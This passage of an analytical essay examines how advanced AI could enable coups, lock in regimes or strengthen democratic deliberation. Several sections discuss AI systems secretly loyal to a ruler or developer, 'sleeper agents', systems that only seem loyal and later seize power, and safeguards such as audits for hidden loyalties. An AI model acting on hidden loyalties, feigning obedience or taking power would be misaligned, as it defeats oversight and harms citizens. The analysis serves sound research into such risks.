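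In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could free a leader from relying on human supporters, who have loyalties and ambitions of their own. AI systems could instead be loyal to a single person. A leader with such systems in the army and the civil service would not need to persuade anyone to support an illegal order. After taking power, he could also use AI to replace striking workers and eventually the people who had helped him.

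The three researchers do not expect AI systems to be this loyal to a leader by default. They expect pressure to make military AI follow the law, but think a head of state could weaken that requirement during a crisis. In one of their scenarios, a country hurries to build robot soldiers to match a rival's and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which should come first if the two conflict. In another, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to prioritize his instructions, and the courts allow it.

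This argument applies only to AI much more advanced than today's, and only after governments have given it a large role in important institutions. Forethought also notes that such coups could happen in autocracies as well as democracies. If one autocrat could replace another this way, individual rulers would be less secure, but the country would be no more democratic.

Automation could also change how armies disobey. Suppose a ruler orders 20 army units to fire on protesters, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 12%, and one refusal may encourage others, as in Romania in 1989. If the same AI model controls every unit, they will probably all obey or all refuse. If the model also has a 10% chance of refusing, the ruler has a 90% chance of complete obedience and a 10% chance of losing his whole army at once. He would face fewer small mutinies, but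 a single fault in the model could end his rule.

Robot armies would still depend on people, because they would need factories, maintenance and supplies, as *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* acknowledges. But a strike by mechanics would take time to disable an army, while soldiers can immediately refuse to fire. A ruler who needed mechanics but not soldiers might be able to crush a protest before a strike had any effect.

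### Why allies might refuse to help

A ruler would still need human help to acquire a loyal machine army, and his helpers could foresee that he might not need them afterwards. He could promise to keep them rich and powerful, but they would have no way to make him keep that promise. The elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory faces the same problem when it promises to treat citizens well. Generals and company directors who understood this would have good reason to oppose giving one person control.

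Fear of one another may even lead elites to choose elections. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) presents a model in which competitive elections are the best way for ruling elites to share power, even without redistribution or a threat of revolt. Losing an election is less dangerous than losing a civil war, and the loser can try again. If this is a common reason for democracy, it would remain even if AI made workers unnecessary. Several companies or factions with similar AI could still prefer elections to fighting.

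But elites can compete without giving everyone a vote. Before 1832, Britain held contested parliamentary elections in which less than 10% of adults could vote. Rivalry among AI companies might preserve elections of this kind, with power passing between wealthy groups while most people had no say. Countries that already have universal suffrage start from a better position, because a faction that tried to take votes away would give its rivals an easy way to win public support.

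Rivalry also works only while no faction is far ahead. In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar accepted that almost everyone, including many current elites, would lose if a tiny group took control. She worries that they might still fail to stop it. AI could develop faster than institutions respond, the leading group could hide what it was doing, and large profits could persuade other wealthy people to cooperate.

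### Whether the machines would obey

A ruler would be unwise to dismiss his soldiers until he could trust their AI replacements, and that trust would be hard to establish. According to Forethought, there are already demonstrations of AI "sleeper agents", which hide their true goals until they can act on them. The head of an AI company could make military systems secretly loyal to himself, and tests might not reveal it. A ruler who bought robot guards from such a company might be putting his security under a rival's control.

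The demonstrations show that AI systems can secretly disobey, but not that they commonly do, and they are weak evidence of how reliable AI will be in ten years. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to make their systems follow instructions. A disobedient system might not side with protesters. It might obey an order to arrest them and go further than the ruler intended.

Unreliable AI would not necessarily protect democracy. Forethought points out that someone could stage a coup with AI systems that only seemed loyal and later took power for themselves. The ruler would have lost power, but citizens would still be unable to remove their government.

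Rulers will also compare machines with the people they already have, who are unreliable too. A secure autocrat has little reason to rely on an untested robot guard. But an autocrat who expects his own officers to arrest him next week might accept a machine with a 10% chance of disobeying, because the officers are more dangerous.

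## Could AI make a form of government close to permanent?

Replacing soldiers with machines would remove one cause of a ruler's fall, but a nearly permanent regime would have to survive all the others too. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make such a regime technologically feasible. They think that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. The goal might be to carry out a dictator's wishes or to preserve democratic decision-making.

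### Storing a goal, carrying it out and defending it

The argument starts from the observation that later generations have always lost or reinterpreted their founders' wishes. Writing helped preserve those wishes, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. An AGI could question the founders at length about difficult cases, and the institution could keep a copy of the AGI to consult later. Storing the copy exactly would be fairly easy, because software consists of discrete numbers and error-correcting codes can restore any that change by accident. Further copies on other continents would survive a local disaster.

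The AGI would then have to act on the goal without gradually changing it. It must keep learning to act competently, but learning might alter its values, as it sometimes alters people's. Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly resetting AI systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. For hard cases, the institution could start fresh copies of the original AGI and present the arguments to each in a different order. Suppose the AGI's task is to protect elections, and a man who has made ten digital copies of himself demands eleven votes. If the AGI copies disagreed about his demand, the institution could choose a safe compromise and keep its systems from considering the question in future. It could even halt progress in philosophy and technology so that fewer such questions arose.

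Lastly, the institution would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. The researchers assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic power, and can build more loyal AI systems than there are people. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more. At that price, having an AGI watch one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. Computing has historically become at least six times cheaper per decade, and if that continued, the cost would fall to about $2,400 after 20 years. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such close surveillance would be necessary, because it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unoccupied parts of space.

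### Removing the old causes of collapse

The three researchers propose a remedy for each of several things that have brought down governments in the past.

| Cause of instability | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government, or one overwhelmingly strong power |
| Ageing and death | Soviet policy changed after Stalin died | Medicine that ends ageing, or AGI that does not age |
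| New technology that favours new values | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | Reaching a point where no major inventions remain, or having too large a lead for inventions to matter |
| Disloyal soldiers and officials | Romania's army turned on Ceauşescu | Aligned AGI in every essential job |
| Popular revolt | Crowds drove out the shah of Iran | Overwhelming force and surveillance |

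This list leaves out some historical causes, such as economic failure and rulers who call votes they wrongly expect to win. An economic crisis would be less dangerous to a ruler who had machines in place of soldiers and civil servants, who can desert when their pay loses its value.

### Feasible does not mean likely

Finnveden and colleagues claim that extreme stability is feasible, not that it is likely. They leave open whether anyone would want an institution that stable, and say it might not be possible immediately after AGI is invented. They consider their arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption solid. They are less certain that AGI systems would reliably pursue the intended goals and keep doing so, because they cannot rule out every source of drift.

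The researchers are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because a government could achieve that by giving up growth and new technology. Lasting a trillion years would involve leaving the Earth before the sun destroyed it, and perhaps meeting alien civilisations. Aliens aside, the researchers think a society could more likely than not be stable for that long. They consider the case for a probability of at least 20% fairly robust.

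None of these figures is a forecast that a permanent regime will exist. For illustration, suppose there is a 60% chance that lasting stability is feasible. If it is, suppose there is a 20% chance that some group becomes dominant enough to attempt it, and a 30% chance that such a group wants to freeze an undemocratic government. The chance of all three is then 3.6%, which is far below 60% but would still be alarming for an outcome that might last millions of years.

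### When every copy makes the same mistake

Error correction depends on copies failing independently. Suppose three AI judges vote on whether an order breaks the constitution, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when two or three of them err together, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

Five judges would reach a wrong verdict only about 0.001% of the time. An institution with thousands of copies could apparently make mistakes arbitrarily rare.

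AI judges with the same training are likely to share mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong 1% of the time, and half of those errors come from a training flaw that misleads all of them. Three judges deciding by majority vote would then reach a wrong verdict about 0.51% of the time, 17 times as often as independent judges would, and a thousand judges would still be wrong 0.5% of the time.

Finnveden and colleagues say errors can fairly be treated as independent when small hardware faults cause them, but not when a larger event does, such as a meteor hitting the computer. Errors from a flaw in training aren't independent either, because the flaw affects every copy. To remove drift that is effectively random, they propose majority votes among AI systems with slightly different backgrounds. The votes would not remove drift that pushed every system in the same direction.

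Today's models share many of their mistakes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), AI judges predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of something, such as a web page. Sixteen votes from one judge were worth only about two independent votes.

Using models from different companies does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. A standard formula converts such overlap into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth

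*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Here *r* was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similarly correlated models would be worth only about 2.6. The corresponding figure for the human annotators was 5.8.

As models improve, their mistakes may not become more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even after allowing for shared developers. Using a variety of models still has some value. In *SynthAVE* (2026), errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and a panel of 21 judges did better than any single member.

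These tests used questions like those in exams and product listings. An institution that spent heavily on its own stability could build judges in very different ways, and it might find most of their flaws before using them. But the results are a good reason to reject any estimate of a regime's lifespan that multiplies the error rates of its copies as if their errors were independent.

Shared mistakes might also do more damage to the founder's goal than to the regime. If every copy of the AI misread a dictator's instructions in the same way, no copy would report the error, and the government could pursue the wrong policy forever without becoming any easier for citizens to remove. The regime would be in danger if the flaw let an attacker take control, since a hack that worked on one copy would probably work on all of them. Finnveden and colleagues list cybersecurity as their main uncertainty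 about how much control a dominant institution would need.

### Constitutions, immortal rulers and designed citizens

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have effects that last as long as civilisation does. He is mainly concerned with the persistence of values, which he considers much more important than the survival of any particular regime, but several of the mechanisms he describes also apply to forms of government.

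A government could try to make its constitution close to permanent by having an AGI enforce it. The government would train the AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcement its goal, then have every military and police robot obey the AGI. Copies in several places would protect the AGI from destruction, and the original version could check whether later versions had drifted. MacAskill compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A single country could do this within its borders, and two countries could use a shared AGI to enforce a treaty.

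Such enforcement could also make a ruler's promises believable. If an AGI had orders to protect the wealth of a would-be dictator's allies, they could be less afraid that he would discard them later. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, citizens do not trust an elite to keep making payments to them. An AGI could guarantee those payments, so an elite might be able to prevent a revolution without holding elections.

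An immortal ruler would not need a successor. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. That would prevent coups only if the copies were willing to obey each other. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could come into conflict. A ruler would probably be safer with AI systems that had no ambitions of their own.

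A regime could also design the people or AI systems that came after it. MacAskill thinks the population of a future dictatorship would probably be designed to support its leader. The government would then have little need for secret police. A democracy could also become less able to change if each generation chose the next one's values, because young people would be less likely to question their parents' beliefs.

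The remaining mechanisms concern competition between countries, which can force governments to change. It would no longer do so if one government controlled the world. It could also become much weaker under "defence dominance", when defending territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers learned to overcome them, but MacAskill thinks advanced technology might make the advantage permanent, especially between distant star systems. Each government could then keep its territory indefinitely, whether or not it was democratic.

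### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for only 10 years but use those years to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment might therefore come before permanent rule is technically possible.

Whether the process leads to permanence depends on how quickly the danger falls. Suppose a regime faces a 10% risk of collapse in its first term. If every later term carries the same risk, its chance of surviving *n* terms is 0.9 to the power *n*, which approaches zero. If the risk halves each term, its chance of surviving for ever is

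0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 81%.

*Survival Strategies* (2008) gives a shortcut for a very similar case. If the chance of surviving the first period is *p*, and each later chance is the previous one raised to the power *b*, the chance of surviving for ever is *p* raised to the power 1/(1 − *b*). With *p* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.5, this is 0.9², or 81%. (This *b* is not the exit rate in the two-state model.)

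The table adds a case in which the risk halves until it reaches 1% and then stays there.

| Terms completed | Risk stays at 10% | Risk halves every term | Risk halves, but never falls below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 82% | 81% |
| 10 | 35% | 81% | 78% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 81% | 52% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 81% | 31% |
| 500 | Almost zero | 81% | 0.6% |

It is more realistic to assume that the risk of destruction never falls below some minimum. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, showed that something could have a chance of surviving forever if the number of its independent backups kept growing, even quite slowly. But they expected risks that affect every backup at once to dominate in practice, and if the total of these risks never falls towards zero, eventual destruction is certain. A flaw shared by every copy of a ruling AI would be one such risk.

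People living under such a regime would take little comfort in knowing that it would eventually collapse. If each term lasted ten years, a regime with a 1% risk of collapse per term would last another 1,000 years on average. If the risk stayed at 10% per term but each term was twice as long as the last, starting at ten years, the regime would still eventually fall, but it would have about an even chance of surviving for 1,000 years.

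These calculations assume that a regime can keep reducing its risk, which few autocracies have managed. Monarchies, the most durable type in Geddes and colleagues' data, still fell at about 2% a year. AI could plausibly reduce the danger from disloyal officers, but each new term might also bring an unfamiliar threat, such as a rival's more capable model. If new threats appeared as fast as the regime dealt with old ones, its risk would not keep falling and it would not become close to permanent.

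### What each regime would store

An AGI can enforce a form of government only if the founders specify what it should preserve. Their choice would also determine whether people could later change that form of government.

| Form of government | What the AGI would preserve | Remaining way out |
|---|---|---|
| Personal autocracy | The ruler's mind or instructions | A change of mind by the ruler or his copy |
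| Party or military rule | A doctrine, or the rules for choosing leaders | A decision by insiders |
| Epistocracy | The exam, and the rule that only those who pass hold power | A vote by those who pass |
| AI epistocracy | The ruling model, or a method for choosing its successor | Any human power to overrule it |
| Technocracy or algocracy | An agency's mandate or a program's rules | A decision by whoever can amend them |
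| Futarchy | The rule that markets choose policies | New aims, if voters can still change the welfare measure |
| Competitive authoritarianism | Electoral rules that favour the incumbents | An opposition victory |
| Democracy | Voting rights and an honest count | The next election |

Personal autocracy is the simplest form of government to preserve, because the AGI only has to ask what the ruler wants. An epistocracy would be harder to preserve, because knowledge changes. An economics exam from 1926 would be a poor test of competence today, so somebody would have to keep revising it. If the AGI did that, it would effectively decide who could govern.

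This problem is worse for an AI epistocracy, which justifies its rule by claiming that the AI knows best. The surest way to prevent drift is to keep restoring an old version of the AI, but after a century a newer system might be far wiser. The regime could let the old model choose its successor, which might allow the regime's values to change, or it could ban better AI and give up its claim to know best. A ban might keep the regime in power, but it would then rule by force like any other autocracy.

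If an AGI permanently enforced Hanson's version of futarchy, elected representatives could still redefine welfare, but they could not take policy decisions back from the markets. If the founders also fixed the welfare measure, voters would control neither the government's aims nor its policies.

Competitive authoritarianism is the least suited to permanence, because the opposition can still win elections. Even if an AGI had preserved Hungary's electoral rules and counted the votes honestly, Orbán would have lost office in 2026. To keep him in office permanently, it would have had to prevent the opposition from winning, and the regime would then have stopped being competitive. Such rulers could use AI to entrench themselves, but only by changing the form of government.

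Democracy could benefit from the same tools. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution able to prevent revolutions could still let people change it by voting. They suggest it might be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as elections and moral reflection. MacAskill thinks the American founders might prove to have done something similar, if their liberal values shape the institutions that AGI enforces. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues for managing the far future by adapting existing liberal institutions rather than inventing radical new ones.

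Even founders with good intentions can entrench a bad rule. The US Constitution barred any amendment to end the slave trade before 1808. That clause expired after two decades, but an AGI could have enforced a version with no end date for as long as it ran. A country that used AGI to protect elections would be safer if it preserved the voters' power to change the rules and left most of the rules open to revision.

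### Competition, drift and decay

Hanson doubts that immortality would make anyone's values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he observes that companies, cities and nations can outlive their members but often change their values. Software also stops working properly over time, even though it does not age.

The comparison with cities is only partly convincing. A city changes largely because new people replace the old ones, and nobody can return its residents to the opinions of 1926, but an institution could restore an AI system to an earlier state. Software is a better comparison. Old programs often fail because the systems around them change, and an AGI that an institution kept resetting would also become less suited to a changing world. The institution would have to either let the AGI learn, which could cause drift, or prevent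 the world from changing.

Hanson also doubts that any one power would take over the world. Of the scenarios MacAskill gives, he thinks only a sudden leap in one AI system's abilities could plausibly lead to this, and he considers such a leap unlikely. Without one, many competing powers might remain, and competition would still favour some values over others. He adds that a dominant power on Earth would probably meet alien competitors in about a billion years, which would stop it from lasting for ever but would not help people living under it before then.

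MacAskill's 2025 essay relies less on a single AI system. He argues that AI could speed up its own development so much that a country with a small lead would soon be far stronger than the rest. This is possible, but it assumes that rivals cannot copy the leader's methods, steal its models or attack before the gap becomes too large. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast AI will improve and how far its benefits will spread.

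A dominant government would have another problem if Hanson's wider theory of "cultural drift" is right. As *Considerations on Cultural Drift* summarises it, the world now has far fewer distinct cultures, they change faster, and they hardly ever die out, so bad customs can spread with little correction. A world government would have no successful neighbour to imitate and no rival to defeat it, so its mistakes could accumulate. They could make it poorer or less competent but might not end it, because a state with no rivals and a loyal machine army could survive a great deal of decline.

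Hanson warns that attempts to prevent a bad lock-in could cause one. MacAskill's book proposed limits on competition between countries and a long period of reflection on values. Hanson thinks any authority strong enough to enforce these measures could itself come to dominate the world. His warning also applies to a global institution that used AGI to protect democracy, because whoever controlled the institution could turn it against elections.

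### Rival states

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, the writer and grantmaker Holden Karnofsky agrees that technology could remove many sources of change, including death, natural disasters and a government's limited ability to monitor society. He is much less sure that it could remove competition between societies, since advanced states could still attack each other. He suggests three ways this competition might end: one country could gain an enormous lead, the major powers could agree to divide up space, or defence could become much easier than attack.

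Karnofsky thinks continued competition might reward the most aggressive and hardest-working digital beings until they filled most of the galaxy. Individual regimes would rise and fall, but nothing in this process would favour elections, so competition threatens particular autocracies more clearly than autocracy in general. He also describes a future in which societies deliberately protect freedom and unpredictability. He says he is "far from confident" in this part of his thinking.

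The methods that best prevent drift are dangerous for a regime with rivals. A regime that stopped technological progress would fall behind neighbours that continued, and one that kept resetting its AI would be slower to learn from a war. A regime could avoid these dangers by first conquering its rivals or reaching an agreement with them. MacAskill suggests a treaty enforced by AGI, but each side would have to verify that the other's military systems were loyal to the treaty. He expects such verification to require advances in reading an AI system's goals directly from its internal workings.

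Rivalry also weakens one answer to the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues say that a dominant institution would need only a fairly simple solution, because it could use slow, expensive AI of roughly human ability and ban anything more dangerous. But a country still competing for dominance might have to use the most capable AI it could build, even if that AI hadn't been fully tested. It would therefore have to keep more dangerous AI under control before it could rely on the simpler solution. If it failed, misaligned AI might rule instead, which would also be non-democratic and might last just as long.

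### Rulers who change their minds

Even a secure dictator might eventually give up power. Taiwan's Chiang Ching-kuo helped run an authoritarian state for decades before he ended martial law in 1987. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody might want an institution whose goal even they could never change. If so, a ruler would probably keep the power to change the instructions he gave it.

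A dictatorship could last longer under machines that follow a dead ruler's orders than under an immortal ruler who could still restore elections. If the immortal ruler had a 0.5% chance of restoring elections each year, he would do so after 200 years on average, and he would have a 92% chance of doing so within 500 years. An AGI told to preserve a dead ruler's original wishes might have almost no chance of ever restoring elections.

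A constant 0.5% is probably too optimistic for the rulers who matter most. MacAskill thinks people who seize global power are especially likely to be sadistic or narcissistic, and a dictator could avoid hearing any good argument against his rule. Rulers willing to step down would also leave office sooner, so the longest-lasting regimes would tend to belong to those who were unwilling. Future technology might even let a ruler choose his own beliefs, and a fanatic could then make himself permanently certain that he was right.

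## Could AI strengthen democracy instead, and what would keep a change of regime reversible?

AI could help democracy last by informing voters, monitoring their representatives and making public debate more productive. Experiments suggest that it can improve small discussions, but none has tested whether it makes a country less likely to lose its democracy. If it did, it would lower *a* in the two-state model, the yearly rate at which democracies fall. Halving *a* from 1% to 0.5% would double the average life of a democracy to 200 years and cut the long-run share of non-democracies from 25% to 14%. This would not help people whose democracy had already fallen. Their prospects would depend on *b*, the yearly rate at which non-democracies become democracies, and therefore on whether anyone had preserved a means of restoring democracy.

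### Information, representation and control

In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political scientist Andrew Hall sets out three tasks: using AI to give citizens and governments better information, making sure it represents people faithfully, and governing it effectively. He does not expect AI to settle conflicts over values.

Hall cites research showing that where American newspapers covered politicians more intensively, voters knew more about the candidates and voted less along party lines, and legislators worked harder. AI might bring these benefits to far more people, but today's models can use sources uncritically. Hall's team found that models in Japan recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they had access to plenty of material on the party's website and very little from established newspapers. A ruling party could exploit this weakness by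 publishing a great deal of its own material while independent papers stayed behind paywalls.

On representation, Hall imagines a tireless AI delegate for every citizen. It could follow council meetings, comment on proposed regulations, claim benefits the citizen had overlooked and track what elected representatives did between elections. This would help most where many people each have a little at stake. If a bad contract costs 10,000 residents €20 each, hardly anyone will spend an evening reading it, although together they lose €200,000. A delegate could read it for a few cents and find the other residents affected.

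Hall's own experiments show that such delegates are far from reliable. When he and his colleagues gave agents repetitive, grinding work, the agents more often adopted the persona of an aggrieved Marxist, so a delegate's politics might drift from its owner's. In another test, AI matched professional advisers' recommendations on shareholder votes quite well, but small changes in the wording of a proposal easily reversed its advice.

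A more serious problem for democracy is that a few companies control the systems these AI delegates run on and can alter them at any time. A government that wanted to influence millions of delegates would only need to pressure those companies. A delegate with enough information to represent its user would also hold a detailed record of her political views, which the police might demand.

That leads to Hall's third task. He considers the principles that AI companies have published, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, serious work but not binding law, because each company writes, interprets and enforces its own document and can rewrite it at any time. He suggests that companies, researchers, civil society and governments negotiate binding rules at a convention. A company might also accept outside reviewers with the power to halt its work if its competitors did too. Government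 by AI agents alone looks less promising so far. When Hall asked a group of agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they achieved almost nothing of substance.

Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta and two other firms, and he opposes slowing AI down. Both are reasons for caution about his optimism, but they make the failures he reports more credible.

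In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2024) proposes that citizens draft the principles used to train AI models, through hearings, assemblies and online consultations. The law would then require or strongly encourage developers to train every leading model in the country on those principles. Citizens could argue about the rules in public, though they might still be unable to tell why a model had made a particular decision. Abiri accepts that the proposal depends on whether training a model on written principles works as its developers say, which he does not test. The proposal also depends on who runs the drafting, because an elected government that controlled the process could write its own preferences into every leading model before the next election.

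### Experiments in finding common ground

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI and public debate. The researchers tested a system with small groups of people in Britain. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

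Each member of a group, usually of five, privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. The members ranked these, criticised the winner in writing and then ranked a revised set.

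The researchers compared the AI with human mediators by choosing one random member of each of 75 groups to mediate and offering that person a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals. Their statements were shorter, but members endorsed the AI's more strongly even after the researchers accounted for length. Outside judges saw no difference in how fairly the AI and human statements summarised the group's opinions.

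The groups also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, roughly a shift from 60–40 to 64–36. People who only read each other's opinions did not converge. But opinions also converged in the rounds that the human mediators won, so mediation itself may matter more than the machine.

A sample of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, then used the system to discuss nine questions over three weeks. Opinion on five of the questions shifted in a consistent direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The sessions did not include the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly would normally hear, so the results cannot show whether participants became better informed.

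A mediator also has to decide how much weight to give a minority. People who disagreed with their group's majority made up 29% of participants on average. Their views received 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after the critiques. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that designers can change this balance by choosing a different rule for combining preferences.

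| Statement | Ratings | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 6, 1 | 5.6 | 1 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.8 | 4 |

A system that maximises the average rating will choose A, and so will a ranked vote, since four of the five people prefer it. A system that protects the least satisfied person will choose B. Researchers tried both the average-rating rule and the least-satisfied rule on a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. Either rule may be defensible, but whoever sets it has some power over the result, and participants might never notice if it changed.

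Later experiments have used AI to prepare people for discussion instead of summarising what they think. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Participants first spent seven minutes answering a chatbot's questions about their own reasoning, writing down their thoughts alone, or watching an unrelated video. They then discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, by text.

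Groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video and 0.27 compared with writing alone. An average chatbot group would score higher than about 62% of the video groups. The benefit came from groups that had members on both sides of the question. The language model that acted as the chatbot also scored the discussions, so it might have given higher scores to people who had picked up its way of arguing, but the researchers checked the scores against another model and, for a sample of 108 messages, against human judgement.

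Among people who used the chatbot, opinions shifted after the session with it. In the other two conditions, they shifted after the group discussion. The chatbot's questions may therefore influence people before they have heard from anyone else, although the researchers told it to stay neutral. An earlier study, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), tested AI help during the conversation itself. One person in a divisive online conversation had an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. Both people became more willing to let their opponents express and promote their views, and neither changed position on the policy. This tolerance may matter more than agreement for the survival of democracy, because voters who can tolerate their opponents have less reason to support a leader who promises to silence them. An AI that doesn't change opinions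 is also less useful for propaganda.

### From a few people to a whole country

Automation could let many more people take part in debates of this kind. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes an online platform built at Stanford University that manages speaking turns and the agenda without a human moderator. The platform also nudges quiet participants to speak and can suggest arguments the group has neglected. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025.

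In a randomised trial in Finland, one set of participants met in person with a human moderator, another met by video call with a human moderator, and a third used the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. Gelauff and his co-authors developed the platform, but another team ran the trial. The developers acknowledge that they have not managed to reproduce online the bonds that strangers can form over shared meals and coffee breaks.

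Cheaper moderation will not help if people stay away. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,850 people in Germany were told, at random, that either AI or humans would perform tasks such as fact checking and summarising arguments in a discussion. Those told that AI would do the work were less interested in joining and expected the discussion to be of lower quality. The effect was smaller among people who saw more benefit in AI. An assembly run by AI might therefore underrepresent people who distrust AI, which would be a serious flaw if AI was the subject under discussion.

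Time is also a limit. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions but that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes sending AI representatives to deliberate for them. This would remove the limit on how many people can take part, but probably also much of the benefit that Li and colleagues found, because people would no longer practise explaining themselves to someone who disagreed.

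### Advice or a binding decision

A government might go further and treat an AI summary of public opinion as a decision. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that this would disempower citizens. They support using such summaries as a guide, to reveal common ground or a badly framed question, but not as a substitute for a vote.

Revel and Pénigaud's argument is partly about equality. Everyone can understand that each ballot counts once, and anyone can check a count, but nobody can confirm in the same way that a language model gave every paragraph equal attention. People on the losing side of a bitter dispute need a reason to accept the result, and a procedure they can follow provides one. Revel and Pénigaud also think somebody must be answerable for a decision. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything, but it can't be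 answerable because it has no principles of its own and holds no office it could lose.

The Habermas Machine worked with groups of about five people, and researchers have not established whether a summary stays faithful when thousands contribute. A citizens' assembly also becomes a group that can defend its proposals in public, unlike people who each type a paragraph into a website.

One reply is that citizens could approve the AI's statement in an ordinary referendum. This would restore a count that people can check, which answers most of the objection. But the AI would still have power over the agenda. If it put only statement A to the vote, the fifth member in the table above would never learn that B existed.

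Agreement may also be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas conceived it, in which people reach their own conclusions through discussion. This concern is more pressing when elections are weak. An autocrat could run a large consultation each year, publish a statement that most participants endorsed, and claim that the country does not need opposition parties. Even if the statement accurately summarised participants' views, citizens could not remove him if he ignored it.

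### Six ways to keep an exit open

Better debate does little for people whose government no longer has to listen to them. Other proposals are meant to let people take back power after it has passed to a ruler, a group of experts or a machine.

| Safeguard | Cause of persistence it addresses | Who would enforce it | How an incumbent could remove it | Adoption by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
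| Powers that expire unless renewed | Emergency measures that nobody repeals | Legislature and courts | Renew them with a loyal majority | Common in other laws, but not a general rule for government AI |
| AI that follows the law | Machines that carry out orders people would refuse | Developers and courts | Change the law or retrain the system | In some companies' own principles |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Secret control by a ruler or a developer | Independent auditors | Appoint friendly auditors or plead secrecy | Research trials |
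| Shared access to leading systems | An executive that outmatches parliament, courts and opposition | Legislature and suppliers | Cancel the others' access | Voluntary and partial |
| Several independent suppliers | Dependence on one company or model | Procurement officials | Favour a loyal supplier | US guidance for agencies |
| Enough people who can take over | Loss of the skill to govern without AI | Legislature and public auditors | Stop hiring | EU rules on human oversight, not on staffing |

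No country appears to have required law-following AI throughout its government, or audits specifically for hidden loyalties.

### Powers that run out

An expiry date makes a power easier to end when politicians disagree about it. In a parliament with two chambers, repealing a permanent power normally takes a majority in both. If the power expires every two years, either chamber can end it by refusing to renew it. Suppose each chamber has an independent 50% chance of opposing the power at any vote. A repeal would pass 25% of the time, while a renewal would fail 75% of the time.

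The advantage disappears if one party controls both chambers, and a habit of renewal can weaken it even if no party does. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act an expiry date. It made 14 permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

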